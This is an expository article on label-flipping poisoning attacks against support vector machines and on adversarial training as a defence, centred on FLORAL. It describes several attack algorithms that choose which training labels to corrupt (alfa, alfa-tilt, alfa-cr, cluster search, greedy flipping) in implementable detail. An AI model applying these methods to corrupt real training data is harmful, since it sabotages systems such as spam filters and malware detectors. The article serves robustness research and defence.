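# Training kernel support vector machines against flipped labels as a two-player game

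## Support vector machines, their dual variables and flipped labels

A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that learns a boundary between two classes from labelled examples. Anyone who can change some of those labels before training can push the boundary to the wrong place. One defence is to flip labels on purpose during training. In each round, a simulated adversary flips the labels of influential training points, and the learner then takes a small step to improve the classifier on the altered labels. The central work on this defence is FLORAL (Flipping Labels for Adversarial Learning), which Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) presented in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*. Its simulated adversary identifies influential points by their dual variables, which are numbers that SVM training already produces.

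### The soft-margin SVM and its dual

The training data consist of $n$ inputs $x_i$, each with a label $y_i$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$. An SVM gives every input a score $f(x) = w^\top \phi(x) + b$, where $\phi$ turns the input into a vector of features, and predicts the sign of the score. So $y_i f(x_i)$ is positive exactly when the prediction matches the label. Training demands a bit more than that. It charges a point whenever $y_i f(x_i)$ falls below 1, in proportion to the shortfall. This charge is the hinge loss, and the soft-margin SVM minimises

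$$\frac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C \sum_{i=1}^n \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - y_i f(x_i)\bigr).$$

The margin is the band around the boundary where the score lies between $-1$ and $+1$. It extends a distance $1/\|w\|$ to either side, so a small $\|w\|$ means a wide band. The constant $C$ sets how much width the learner gives up to avoid a violation.

This is the primal problem. To reach the dual, replace each hinge loss by a slack variable $\xi_i \ge 0$ that satisfies $y_i f(x_i) \ge 1 - \xi_i$. Attach a multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$ to that second constraint and a multiplier $\eta_i \ge 0$ to the constraint $\xi_i \ge 0$. Setting the derivatives of the Lagrangian to zero gives

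$$w = \sum_i \lambda_i y_i \phi(x_i), \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i y_i = 0, \qquad \lambda_i + \eta_i = C,$$

and substituting these back leaves a problem in $\lambda$ alone:

$$\min_{\lambda}\; \frac{1}{2}\lambda^\top Q \lambda - \sum_i \lambda_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad y^\top \lambda = 0,\; 0 \le \lambda_i \le C,$$

with $Q_{ij} = y_i y_j K_{ij}$. Here $K_{ij} = k(x_i, x_j)$ is the inner product of $\phi(x_i)$ and $\phi(x_j)$. The function $k$ is the kernel, a measure of how similar two inputs are, and $K$ is the Gram matrix.

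Since the features appear only inside inner products, the learner never has to compute $\phi$ and can use a kernel directly, even one whose feature vectors have infinitely many entries. FLORAL's experiments use the radial basis function kernel, $k(x, x') = \exp(-\gamma \|x - x'\|^2)$, which equals 1 for identical inputs and decays towards 0 as they move apart. With $\gamma = 1$, two points have similarity 0.37 at distance 1 and 0.018 at distance 2. The trained classifier predicts the sign of $\sum_j \lambda_j y_j k(x, x_j) + b$, so each training point shifts the sum towards its own label in proportion to $\lambda_j$, mostly for inputs near it.

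The labels enter the dual only as signs in $Q$ and in the constraint $y^\top\lambda = 0$. Flipping label $i$ flips the signs of the off-diagonal entries in row $i$ and column $i$ of $Q$ and of one term in the constraint. The Gram matrix $K$ doesn't change, so a procedure that alters labels in every round can compute it once and reuse it. The problem also stays convex whatever the labels are.

### Which points carry weight

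At the optimum, two more conditions tie each multiplier to its constraint: $\lambda_i\,(y_i f(x_i) - 1 + \xi_i) = 0$ and $\eta_i \xi_i = 0$. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) uses them to sort the training points by position:

- If $y_i f(x_i) > 1$, the point is on the correct side and beyond the margin. The bracket in the first condition is positive, which forces $\lambda_i = 0$.
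- If $y_i f(x_i) = 1$, the point is exactly on the edge of the margin. Its slack is zero, and $\lambda_i$ can be anything from 0 to $C$.
- If $y_i f(x_i) < 1$, the point violates the margin, either because the classifier gets it wrong or because it is right by too little. Its slack is positive, so $\eta_i = 0$, and $\lambda_i = C$.

Every margin violator therefore has the largest weight the constraints allow, whether the violation is large or small. A point with $\lambda_i > 0$ is usually called a support vector, though the textbook reserves the name for points exactly on the margin. Carmichael and Marron (2017), in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, use the wider sense and divide support vectors into "margin vectors" and "slack vectors".

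For example, suppose four points lie on a line at $-2$, $-1$, $1$ and $2$, with labels $-$, $-$, $+$, $+$. With the linear kernel $k(x,x') = xx'$ and $C = 1$, the solution is $\lambda = (0, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$, which gives $w = 1$, $b = 0$ and $f(x) = x$. The two inner points are on the margin and determine the boundary. The outer points have $y_i f(x_i) = 2$ and $\lambda_i = 0$, so deleting them would not change $f$.

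The clean example has no violators, so we flip the label at $2$. The labels are now $-$, $-$, $+$, $-$, and no single threshold separates them. The optimum is $w = 0$ and $b = -1$, so the classifier predicts the negative class everywhere. One dual solution is $\lambda = (0, \tfrac13, 1, \tfrac23)$. The point at the cap is the one at $1$, whose label is correct, while the flipped point sits on the margin. So a dual variable equal to $C$ can mark a point that disagrees with the current classifier, but it doesn't determine whether the label or the classifier is wrong. The flipped point had a dual variable of zero before the flip, so a point can be irrelevant to the clean classifier and still do a lot of damage once its label is wrong.

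Reading a point's position off its dual variable has two caveats. First, every violator has $\lambda_i = C$, but a point with $\lambda_i = C$ need not be a violator. If $C = \tfrac12$ in the clean example, the solution stays the same and both inner points are at the cap, even though the classifier gets them right with no slack. Second, the dual can have several solutions. In the flipped example, $\lambda = (\tfrac14, 0, 1, \tfrac34)$ is also optimal and yields the same classifier as the solution above, but it ranks the points at $-2$ and $-1$ in the opposite order. *Data-Dependent Complexity of First-Order Methods for Support Vector Machines* (Hough and Vavasis, 2025) makes both observations for a variant of the SVM that also penalises $b$. An optimal dual variable strictly below the cap proves that a point has zero slack, but the same point can be below the cap in one solution and at it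 in another.

The number of points at the cap depends heavily on $C$, and Carmichael and Marron give explicit thresholds. Let $D$ be the largest distance between two points of opposite classes and $m$ the size of the larger class. If the classes are balanced and $C$ is below $2/(mD^2)$, every dual variable equals $C$, and $w$ points from one class mean to the other. In the four-point example that threshold is $1/16$. All training points then tie when ranked by dual variable, which is awkward for any method that uses the ranking to pick out the most influential ones. If the classes are separable and $G$ is the gap between them, any $C$ above $2/G^2$ gives the same classifier as forbidding violations altogether.

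### Label poisoning

The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls a subset of the training data and inserts or modifies examples there. Evasion attacks instead alter the inputs to a trained model. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides poisoning attacks into those that change labels, those that change inputs and those that change both. Label poisoning, or label flipping, changes only the labels.

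Label flipping is hard to spot because every input in the poisoned dataset is genuine. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, describe two kinds of system that could be attacked this way. One is a spam filter that learns from users' reports, where an attacker needs only an ordinary account to submit false ones. The other is an online detector of malicious PDFs that asks users to confirm its verdicts and may retrain on the answers.

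The attacker in their analysis wants to maximise the classifier's overall error, whereas a backdoor attack plants one specific misbehaviour and tries to keep ordinary accuracy intact. The attacker has a budget of $L$ flips, all of which count equally, so $z_i \ne y_i$ for at most $L$ points, where $y$ are the original labels and $z$ are the ones the learner receives. Choosing these flips well is itself a hard problem.

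An analysis also has to specify what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model, while a black-box attacker can do little more than submit queries. Xiao and colleagues make the strong assumption that the attacker has perfect knowledge. According to NIST, researchers assume this to test a system against the worst case. Bal and colleagues add the familiar computer security argument that a defence shouldn't depend on the attacker's ignorance. They also note that an attacker without access could fit an SVM to whatever data are available and use it to choose which labels to flip.

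### Why chosen flips are worse than random ones

Wrong labels also occur by accident, and there is a large literature on learning from noisy labels. Random noise is fairly mild. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) trained a linear SVM on 8,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, after giving random wrong labels to a uniformly random subset of the images. Accuracy on 2,000 correctly labelled test images was 0.840 with no flips, 0.813 with 5% flipped, 0.805 with 10% and 0.791 with 20%, so flipping a fifth of the labels lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. These are single runs, and on a companion dataset of clothing images the SVM did slightly better at 20% than at 10%, so the numbers are only a rough reference point.

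An attacker can concentrate label flips on particular inputs. Xiao and colleagues cite a bound from learning theory under which adversarial noise on a fraction $\eta$ of the labels can force a test error of at least $2\eta$. Suppose one input makes up a share $2\eta$ of the data. If an attacker flips the labels on half of its copies, the input has as many positive labels as negative ones, and no learner can tell which half is genuine. A wrong guess gives an error of $2\eta$, so flipping 20% of the labels can produce 40% error. If each copy's label were instead flipped independently with probability 20%, the true label would almost surely keep its majority, given enough copies, and the learner would classify the input correctly. Real datasets rarely have such an input, so the bound doesn't predict the error on any particular dataset, but it shows that the placement of the flips matters as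 well as their number.

Defences built for random noise therefore don't automatically carry over to adversarial flips. One earlier SVM defence replaces $Q$ by its expected value, assuming that every label flips independently with the same probability. Bal and colleagues object that nothing guarantees this assumption holds in practice, and an attacker has good reason to violate it. Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach (2026) extend the FLORAL idea to graphs in *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning*. They still compare their method mainly with noise defences, because few methods target adversarial flips.

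### Adversarial training and its two adversaries

Adversarial training means training a model on data that an algorithm has altered to hurt it. Researchers developed it mainly against evasion attacks on neural networks. In each round the algorithm searches for small changes to the inputs that raise the current model's loss, then updates the model on the changed inputs. Bissessur and colleagues write the direct translation to labels as

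$$\min_\theta \max_{\tilde y}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\bigl(f_\theta(x_i), \tilde y_i\bigr) \quad \text{subject to } \tilde y_i \neq y_i \text{ for at most } k \text{ points},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\ell$ for its loss and $\tilde y$ for the altered labels. FLORAL departs from this template by giving the two sides different objectives, but the alternation between altering labels and updating the model is the same. NIST observes that many defences in this field are empirical, adopted because they seem to work and not because anyone has proved that they must.

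Moving from altered inputs to flipped labels changes when the attack happens, which the formula does not show. A model trained against evasion practises on altered inputs and is later given altered inputs, whereas label poisoning is over before training begins, and the training loop adds its own flips to the corrupted labels. The literature tends to use "attacker" for the source of either set of flips, which invites confusion. Here, the *real attacker* is whoever corrupted the training labels before the learner received them, and the *simulated adversary* is the part of the training algorithm that flips labels in each round.

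The real attacker has a budget $L$ that the learner doesn't know and that may well be zero, whereas the person running the training picks the simulated adversary's flip count $k$. White-box access is an assumption about the real attacker, but the simulated adversary has it because it runs inside the same program and reads the dual variables directly. The real attacker alters the true labels, while the simulated adversary alters whatever labels the learner was given.

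In the formula above, $y_i$ is the label as received, which the real attacker may already have flipped. With two classes, flipping it again restores the true label. Suppose the real attacker has corrupted 100 labels out of 1,000 and the simulated adversary flips 20 in some round. The learner takes its next step on 120 wrong labels if all 20 were clean, but on only 80 if all 20 were corrupted. Bal and colleagues say that on clean data the simulated flips make the classifier less sensitive to any individual label, and that on poisoned data they also undo part of the damage, an effect they call implicit sanitisation. The algorithm cannot detect whether its data is clean or poisoned. How often a simulated flip repairs a label depends on whether the real attacker's targets have large dual variables. They may not, as in the flipped four-point example, where the largest dual variable belonged to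 a correctly labelled point.

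## How an attacker chooses which labels to flip

The real attacker picks the flips before training, but the damage depends on the classifier that the learner later trains on them. Xiao and colleagues write this as one optimisation problem inside another. With $y$, $z$ and $L$ standing as before for the original labels, the received labels and the budget, the attacker solves

$$\max_{z \in \{-1,+1\}^n} R(f_z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_z = \text{the SVM trained on } (x_i, z_i),\quad z_i \neq y_i \text{ for at most } L \text{ points},$$

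where $R$ is the error on correctly labelled data. The inner problem is ordinary SVM training, which is convex and easy. The outer problem is a search over sets of labels. No attacker can compute $R$ exactly, since that would take the whole data distribution, so Xiao and colleagues substitute the SVM's own objective, with the hinge losses measured against the original training labels.

### Why the search is combinatorial

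The four-point example from the previous section shows the difficulty. The points lie at $-2$, $-1$, $1$ and $2$, the true labels are $-$, $-$, $+$, $+$, and the SVM has a linear kernel and $C = 1$. Retraining after different flips gives:

| Flipped points | Retrained classifier | Error on the true labels |
|---|---|---|
| $1$ | threshold between 1 and 2 | 25% |
| $-1$ and $1$ | $f(x) = x/2$ | 0% |
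| $2$ | always negative | 50% |
| $-2$ and $2$ | $f(x) = -x/2$ | 100% |

Flipping the label of the point at 1 causes an error, but also flipping the label of the point at $-1$ removes it. Flipping the labels of both outer points reverses the classifier's predictions. So the harm from a set of flips isn't the sum of the harms from the individual flips, and an attacker who wants the most harmful set must, in principle, retrain the classifier on every candidate set.

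There are far too many possible sets of flips for an attacker to check them all. In the 2012 paper *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tried to find the best 20 flips among 300 training points by exhaustive search, which meant checking more than $7 \times 10^{30}$ combinations. They gave up after a month on a 12-core workstation. The general problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects an algorithm that solves every instance quickly, and practical attacks are all approximations.

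### alfa: alternating between flips and retraining

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert's own attack, alfa (adversarial label flip attack), replaces the nested problem with a single minimisation. Write $V(f, z)$ for the SVM objective of a classifier $f$ on labels $z$, and $f_y$ for the classifier trained on the clean labels. Then alfa looks for

$$\min_z \; V(f_z, z) - V(f_y, z)$$

within the budget. A good set of flips under this criterion fits the clean classifier terribly and the retrained classifier well. The retrained classifier should then do badly on the original labels, though nothing guarantees it. The gain is that attacker and learner now both want $V(f_z, z)$ to be small, so their conflict disappears from the mathematics.

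The algorithm gives each point a number $q_i$ between 0 (keep the label) and 1 (flip it), and proceeds as follows:

1. Train an SVM on the clean labels. For each point, record its hinge loss under the original label, $\xi_i^0$, and under the flipped label, $\xi_i^1$.
2. Hold the new classifier fixed, with losses $\epsilon_i^0$ and $\epsilon_i^1$. Flipping point $i$ then changes the objective in proportion to $d_i = (\epsilon_i^1 - \epsilon_i^0) - (\xi_i^1 - \xi_i^0)$, so choose the $q_i$ that minimise $\sum_i q_i d_i$ subject to $\sum_i q_i \le L$. This is a linear programme. When all flips cost the same, sorting the points by $d_i$ solves it.
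3. Hold the $q_i$ fixed and retrain. Every point now appears twice, once with its original label and weight $1 - q_i$, and once with the flipped label and weight $q_i$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they converge, then flip the $L$ labels with the largest $q_i$.

The new losses start at zero, so the first pass selects the points that the clean classifier gets right by the widest margin. Later passes adjust that choice to account for how the learner would respond. Neither step can increase the objective, and the loop typically converges in 5 to 10 rounds. This took about 3 seconds on 300 points. But the loop can stop at a local minimum rather than the best solution overall.

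### Tilting, relaxing and growing clusters

A year earlier, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, had taken a more direct route: generate many candidate sets of flips by a rule of thumb, and keep the most harmful one. The 2015 paper by Xiao and colleagues modifies this into alfa-tilt, which judges a candidate by how far it rotates the boundary. The angle between the old and new $w$ is computable from the Gram matrix and the dual variables, so this works with any kernel. (The printed formula maximises the cosine of the angle, which would favour the smallest rotation, but the text makes clear that the aim is the largest.)

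To generate a candidate, alfa-tilt draws a random SVM and scores each point by

$$v_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{C} - \beta_1 s_i - \beta_2 r_i,$$

where $s_i$ measures how comfortably the clean classifier gets the point right and $r_i$ does the same for the random classifier. It flips the $L$ points with the lowest scores, retrains and measures the angle, then starts again with another random SVM. The $r_i$ term coordinates the flips so that they pull the boundary in a common direction. With the suggested $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 0.1$ the first term dominates, so the flips fall mostly on points with a dual variable of zero. FLORAL's simulated adversary does the reverse and targets the largest dual variables. Xiao and colleagues reason that a comfortably classified point is likely to become a support vector once its label is wrong, and that this drags the boundary towards it. One weakness is that the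 angle ignores $b$, so alfa-tilt gives no credit to flips that shift the boundary without turning it.

Their second attack, alfa-cr, lets the labels take any real value in an interval and climbs the gradient of the attacker's objective. For that it needs to know how the trained SVM changes when a label changes slightly. Suppose the change is small enough that no point moves on or off the margin. Then points beyond the margin keep $\lambda_i = 0$, violators keep $\lambda_i = C$, and only $b$ and the dual variables of the points on the margin can respond. Differentiating the optimality conditions for those points, indexed by $s$, gives a linear system:

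$$\begin{pmatrix} Q_{ss} & z_s \\ z_s^\top & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \partial \lambda_s / \partial z \\ \partial b / \partial z \end{pmatrix} = - \begin{pmatrix} K_{sn} \circ (z_s \lambda^\top) + S_{sn} \\ \lambda^\top \end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $\circ$ multiplies matrices entry by entry, the subscript $n$ stands for all training points, and $S$ is a diagonal matrix of the current scores $f_z(x_i)$. After each gradient step, the algorithm moves the labels back into their interval and updates the SVM, because points do cross the margin. Periodically, it converts the best soft labels found so far into real flips, choosing the labels that have moved furthest from their original values. It allows one more flip each time until it reaches $L$ flips.

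The correlated-cluster attack uses no gradients. It starts from a few random single flips, each of which seeds a cluster. For every cluster, it tests about $L$ randomly chosen further changes by retraining the SVM and counting errors. It then makes the best change found across all clusters, adds the result to the pool as a new cluster and discards the worst cluster. If a cluster exceeds the budget, the algorithm undoes the flip that is best to reverse. Because it tests changes in combination, this search can find flips that do harm only together, but it requires a very large number of retrainings.

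### One flip at a time

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) uses a simpler greedy search called LFA (label flipping attack). LFA tries flipping each remaining label in turn, retraining each time and measuring the loss on a separate validation set. It keeps the flip that gives the highest loss, then repeats the search with that flip in place. Choosing 20 flips among 100 points this way takes 1,810 retrainings, against roughly $5 \times 10^{20}$ for exhaustive search. Unlike the cluster search, LFA never undoes a flip, and it can miss a pair of flips that do harm only in combination.

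It was still effective in their experiments. They trained on 100 points, with 10 random splits per dataset, and flipped 20% of the labels. The average test error rose by a factor of 2.8 on breast cancer data, 6.0 on handwritten 1s and 7s, and 4.5 on spam. The victim was a linear classifier trained on the hinge loss without the $\|w\|^2$ penalty, which makes it similar to the soft-margin SVM but not identical.

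### Measured damage to undefended SVMs

The 2015 experiments compare the four attacks of Xiao and colleagues with three crude ones, which flip the labels of random points, the points nearest the boundary or the points farthest from it. On a synthetic dataset with a parabolic boundary, the cluster attack flipped 20 of 200 training labels and raised the test error of an RBF-kernel SVM from 2.5% to 21.75%.

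They then used five real datasets, each with 500 training points and 500 test points, and chose $C$ and the kernel width by cross-validation. With 20% of the labels flipped, the optimised attacks raised the error to nearly 50%, while the crude ones hardly reached 30%. The cluster attack was the strongest overall and reached almost 50% on two of the datasets with the RBF kernel. On two others, alfa and alfa-tilt did about as well with much less computation. Since all four are heuristics, the best possible flips could raise the error further.

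These results are awkward for an older argument that bounded kernels such as the RBF make SVMs more robust, by limiting how much one training point can matter. Xiao and colleagues point out that an attacker who flips labels never needs extreme inputs, so bounding their influence doesn't help much. A flexible boundary may even be easier to bend. The 2012 paper has the clearest numbers on this. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert counted what share of the training labels had to be flipped before the test error reached 50%, which on their balanced test sets is no better than guessing. Four of their ten datasets, with 300 training points each, gave:

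| Dataset | Linear, random flips | Linear, alfa | RBF, random flips | RBF, alfa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acoustic | 42.5% | 17.4% | 22.6% | 7.8% |
| covtype | 36.9% | 21.7% | 11.6% | 3.9% |
| dna | 43.5% | 43.2% | 46.7% | 19.2% |
| seismic | 41.3% | 28.1% | 29.3% | 9.6% |

The smallest percentages may overstate how vulnerable the classifiers are. With only 100 training points, randomly flipping 2.5% of the labels was enough to bring the RBF classifier for covtype to 50% error, so it was probably close to guessing before the attack. The RBF percentages also rise with the size of the training set. On seismic, alfa had to flip 4.3% of the labels at 100 points, 7.4% at 200 and 9.6% at 300, while the percentages for linear classifiers stay roughly flat. An RBF classifier trained on more points might therefore be much harder to break than the table suggests.

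Flipping the labels of the farthest points did slightly better than alfa against linear SVMs on several datasets, including dna. It works much less well against RBF kernels, presumably because a distant wrong label changes the boundary only nearby.

### Why some studies find SVMs robust

Bhargava and Stamp (2025) report far more reassuring results in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*. They trained ten kinds of model to sort malware into seven families, and they call their SVM "remarkably robust" to a label-flipping adversarial attack. Its accuracy started at about 96% and barely changed until more than 60% of the training labels were wrong.

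But the experiment flipped the labels of a random share of each family's samples, regardless of how the flips would affect the SVM. Having seven classes also helps the SVM. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other six families, then at 60% flipped the true label still accounts for 40% of a family's samples and each wrong one for only 10%. The true label would remain the most common until about 86% were flipped, compared with 50% for two classes. The experiment shows that an SVM can average out a lot of random noise, but it is little evidence of how an SVM would handle an attacker who chooses which labels to flip.

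The same goes for the mild losses that Khan and Abusaqer measured, since they spread their random flips over ten classes. On clothing images, their linear SVM lost 5.2, 6.6 and 6.0 points of accuracy with 5%, 10% and 20% of labels flipped.

The 2012 experiments compared random flips with flips chosen by alfa on the same data. With 20 of 100 labels flipped on a simple linear pattern, random flips raised a linear SVM's error from 1.8% to 1.9%, while alfa raised it to 21.8%. An SVM designed to tolerate random label noise, using Biggio and colleagues' kernel correction, still performed badly under alfa.

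### Flips that imitate gradient attacks

The SVM attack is hard mainly because the attacker must predict the retrained classifier. An attacker who can change labels during training avoids most of this difficulty. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies distributed learning, where several workers compute gradients on their own data and a server averages them. The attacker sees the current model and the gradients, controls some of the examples, and can choose a limited number of their labels to flip in each round. The attacker tries to make the poisoned gradient point as far away as possible from the honest one.

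Within a round the model is fixed, and the gradient for logistic regression is a sum of one term per example, each linear in the label. The effects of the flips therefore add up. If $\Delta_c$ is the part of the honest gradient that belongs to class $c$, relabelling an input $x$ from $y$ to $c$ gains the attacker $\langle \Delta_c, x\rangle - \langle \Delta_y, x\rangle$, up to a constant factor. Choosing the flips with the largest positive gains until the budget runs out is optimal for that round. It may not be optimal over the whole of training, because flips in one round change the model in later rounds.

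In experiments on images of digits and everyday objects, these flips generally did more damage than the same number of random flips to logistic regression and a small neural network. They also came close to the damage done by an established attack that submits false gradients directly, even when the server replaced the average with a median or a trimmed mean. For a fixed total number of flips, the attacker often did better with access to more examples than by flipping a larger share of fewer examples. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi did not test SVMs, and an attacker who can relabel data every round has more power than one who flips labels once before training.

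### Changing one chosen prediction

An attacker may care about a single decision, such as whether to approve a loan, rather than overall accuracy. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) look for the smallest number of label flips that lets some linear classifier fit the whole altered training set and give a chosen test point the attacker's desired class. They prove that this problem is also NP-complete, and compute bounds instead. For an upper bound, they add many copies of the test point with the desired label, train a classifier, and count the original training points it gets wrong. Flipping those points' labels makes the classifier consistent with the data.

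In one case, flipping two labels was enough to get a handwritten 0 classified as a 4. Averaged over test points, the upper bounds on the number of flips needed ranged from about 1% of the training set for those digits to about 31% for loan data. The high figures are partly due to messy data. If no linear classifier fits all the training labels, the count includes points that the classifier would get wrong without any attack.

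The low figures overstate the danger in a different way, because the definition requires only that a suitable classifier exists, and the learner may settle on another one. When Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels and retrained, the digits classifier gave the desired answer only 17% of the time, compared with 93% for the loan data. To be sure of the result, an attacker would usually need to flip more labels than the minimum or know how the learner trains.

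## Setting up the contest between learner and adversary

Training on flipped labels needs a rule for which labels the simulated adversary flips. The obvious rule is to flip those that hurt the learner most, which makes the contest a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. This game is easier to solve than it looks, but FLORAL rejects it, for reasons that are only partly valid, and uses one in which the two sides have different objectives.

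### The zero-sum version

Let the simulated adversary flip up to $k$ of the received labels $y$, and let the learner pick the classifier with the smallest loss under the worst such flips:

$$\min_{w,b}\;\frac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\,\max_{\tilde y}\,\sum_{i=1}^n \max\bigl(0,\;1-\tilde y_i f(x_i)\bigr) \quad\text{subject to } \tilde y_i\neq y_i \text{ for at most } k \text{ points}.$$

Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Classification*, study this problem without the $\|w\|^2$ term. They are concerned more with honest mistakes than with attacks, and give the example of survey respondents who misreport which contraceptive they use. Bal and colleagues present a closely related formulation as the naive way to do adversarial training on labels. They write the maximum inside the sum, which taken literally would let the adversary choose a separate set of flips for each point, but they presumably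 mean the version above.

To solve the inner maximisation, hold the classifier fixed and write $m_i = y_i f(x_i)$. Point $i$ costs $\max(0, 1-m_i)$ with its received label and $\max(0, 1+m_i)$ with the flipped one, so flipping it adds

$$g(m_i) = \begin{cases} m_i - 1 & \text{if } m_i \le -1,\\ 2m_i & \text{if } -1 < m_i < 1,\\ m_i + 1 & \text{if } m_i \ge 1. \end{cases}$$

The classifier doesn't change, so flipping one label has no effect on the loss at any other point, and the gains add up. Since $g$ increases with $m_i$, the worst labels to flip are those of the $k$ points with the largest $m_i$, leaving out any that the classifier already gets wrong. Sorting the points by $m_i$ finds them, whereas an attacker who has to allow for retraining faces a combinatorial search.

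The learner's side is also manageable, because its worst-case objective has no bad local minima. For any fixed set of flips, the objective is convex in $w$ and $b$, and the maximum of convex functions is convex. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, make the same observation about a broader family of worst-case losses. The convexity argument also holds with a kernel.

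Oddly, Bertsimas and colleagues write the problem as a mixed-integer programme, with two yes-or-no variables per training point. Such programmes can take exponentially long to solve, and Nejati, in *Adjustable Robust Optimization Reformulations for Support Vector Machines*, reports a large speed-up from removing nearly half of those variables. In fact all of them can go. Bertsimas and colleagues first let the adversary flip fractions of labels, which gains it nothing, and then take the dual of the resulting linear programme. This leaves the learner with

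$$\min\; \sum_i \xi_i + kq + \sum_i r_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad q + r_i \ge \varphi_i - \xi_i,\quad q, r_i \ge 0,$$

where $\xi_i$ and $\varphi_i$ are the costs of point $i$ with its received and its flipped label. The yes-or-no variables force $\xi_i$ and $\varphi_i$ to equal the two hinge losses exactly. The worry is presumably that $\xi_i$ appears with a minus sign in the constraint, so a solver might profit from inflating it. But for given $\xi$ and $\varphi$, the best $q$ and $r$ make the objective equal to the largest value of $\sum_{i \notin S}\xi_i + \sum_{i\in S}\varphi_i$ over sets $S$ of at most $k$ points, and that value never falls when a $\xi_i$ or $\varphi_i$ rises. It is therefore enough to require $\xi_i \ge \max(0, 1-m_i)$ and $\varphi_i \ge \max(0, 1+m_i)$. What remains is a linear programme, or a convex quadratic one if the $\|w\|^2$ term is present.

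A limit on the number of flips makes this so easy. *Robust Quadratic Programming with Mixed-Integer Uncertainty* (2017) includes an SVM whose label vector may lie anywhere in a prescribed binary set. Its general problem is intractable to solve exactly, so it uses semidefinite approximations. Instead of counting flips, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues let the adversary shift probability mass from one label to another. Each unit of mass shifted uses $\kappa$ of a total budget, which also covers changes to the inputs. As $\kappa$ tends to infinity, the adversary can no longer change labels, and for many losses the problem becomes ordinary regularised training. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Multiclass Support Vector Machine* (2024) extends this approach to SVMs with several classes. The resulting problem has an exact convex form for linear classifiers and a convex upper bound for kernels.

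Bertsimas and colleagues tested the label-robust SVM on synthetic data, with 25 points in each of two clusters plus ten outliers with random labels. Over 2,000 repetitions, the average test error was 2.57% with the plain hinge loss, 2.64% with a regularised SVM and 2.40% with the label-robust SVM. The gap was wider in the bad runs, with 90th-percentile errors of 3.77%, 3.94% and 3.38%. The gains are modest, and because the wrong labels were random, the results don't show how the method would perform against an attacker.

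### Which points the worst case picks

Sorting by $m_i$ selects the points that the classifier gets right with the most confidence. In the four-point example, the clean classifier $f(x) = x$ gives $m = (2, 1, 1, 2)$ and gains of 3, 2, 2 and 3. With one flip, the adversary picks an outer point, whose dual variable is zero.

With $C = 1$, the learner's best answer is $f(x) = x/2$, which keeps the boundary at zero and halves the scores. With two flips, the best answer is a score of zero everywhere, so the classifier stops making predictions. The scores shrink because the $k$ most confident points now each have a loss of $1 + m_i$, which the learner can reduce by being less confident about them. In this example, the worst-case flips act like an extra penalty on large scores and don't help the learner place its boundary.

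Here, "far from the boundary" means having a high score, which with a kernel needn't mean a large distance in the input space. An RBF score approaches $b$ for inputs far from all the data, so the highest scores tend to occur in the dense middle of a class. A flipped label there has many neighbours with the opposite label, which should make it fairly easy to spot.

### Does the surrogate loss mislead the adversary?

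Bal and colleagues raise three objections to the zero-sum version. One is that both sides care about test accuracy, while the hinge loss is only a surrogate that gives an upper bound on the error. They take this argument from *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023), which addresses the more familiar problem of inputs altered at test time.

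The classification error jumps between 0 and 1, so gradient methods can't minimise it directly. A learner instead minimises a smooth upper bound on the error, such as the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. Lowering this bound limits the error. But raising it doesn't guarantee that an adversary increases the error, which can stay at zero while the bound rises.

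An adversary that maximises cross-entropy can choose an attack that leaves the prediction correct over one that makes it wrong. Suppose there are ten classes and two possible attacks. The first gives the correct class probability 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the rest 0.10 each. The prediction is still correct, and the cross-entropy is 2.21. The second gives the correct class 0.49 and a single wrong class 0.51. The prediction is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71.

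Robey and colleagues' remedy is to have the adversary maximise the negative margin, which is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct one. The negative margin is positive exactly when the prediction is wrong, so an adversary that fully maximises it will find an error whenever one exists within its limits. The learner still minimises the upper bound, so the two sides now have different objectives and the game is non-zero-sum.

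On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, standard adversarial training peaked at 46.7% accuracy under a ten-step attack but fell to 39.9% by the end of training. A version of the new method using ten attack steps peaked slightly lower, at 45.7%, but ended at 45.4%.

The argument doesn't apply directly to flipped labels. Its counterexample requires at least three classes, and FLORAL's basic setting has two. More importantly, the flips that raise the hinge loss most are all on points that the classifier classifies correctly, so $k$ flips add exactly $k$ errors on the altered labels, the most that any $k$ flips can add. An adversary that maximises the surrogate hinge loss therefore also maximises the error count.

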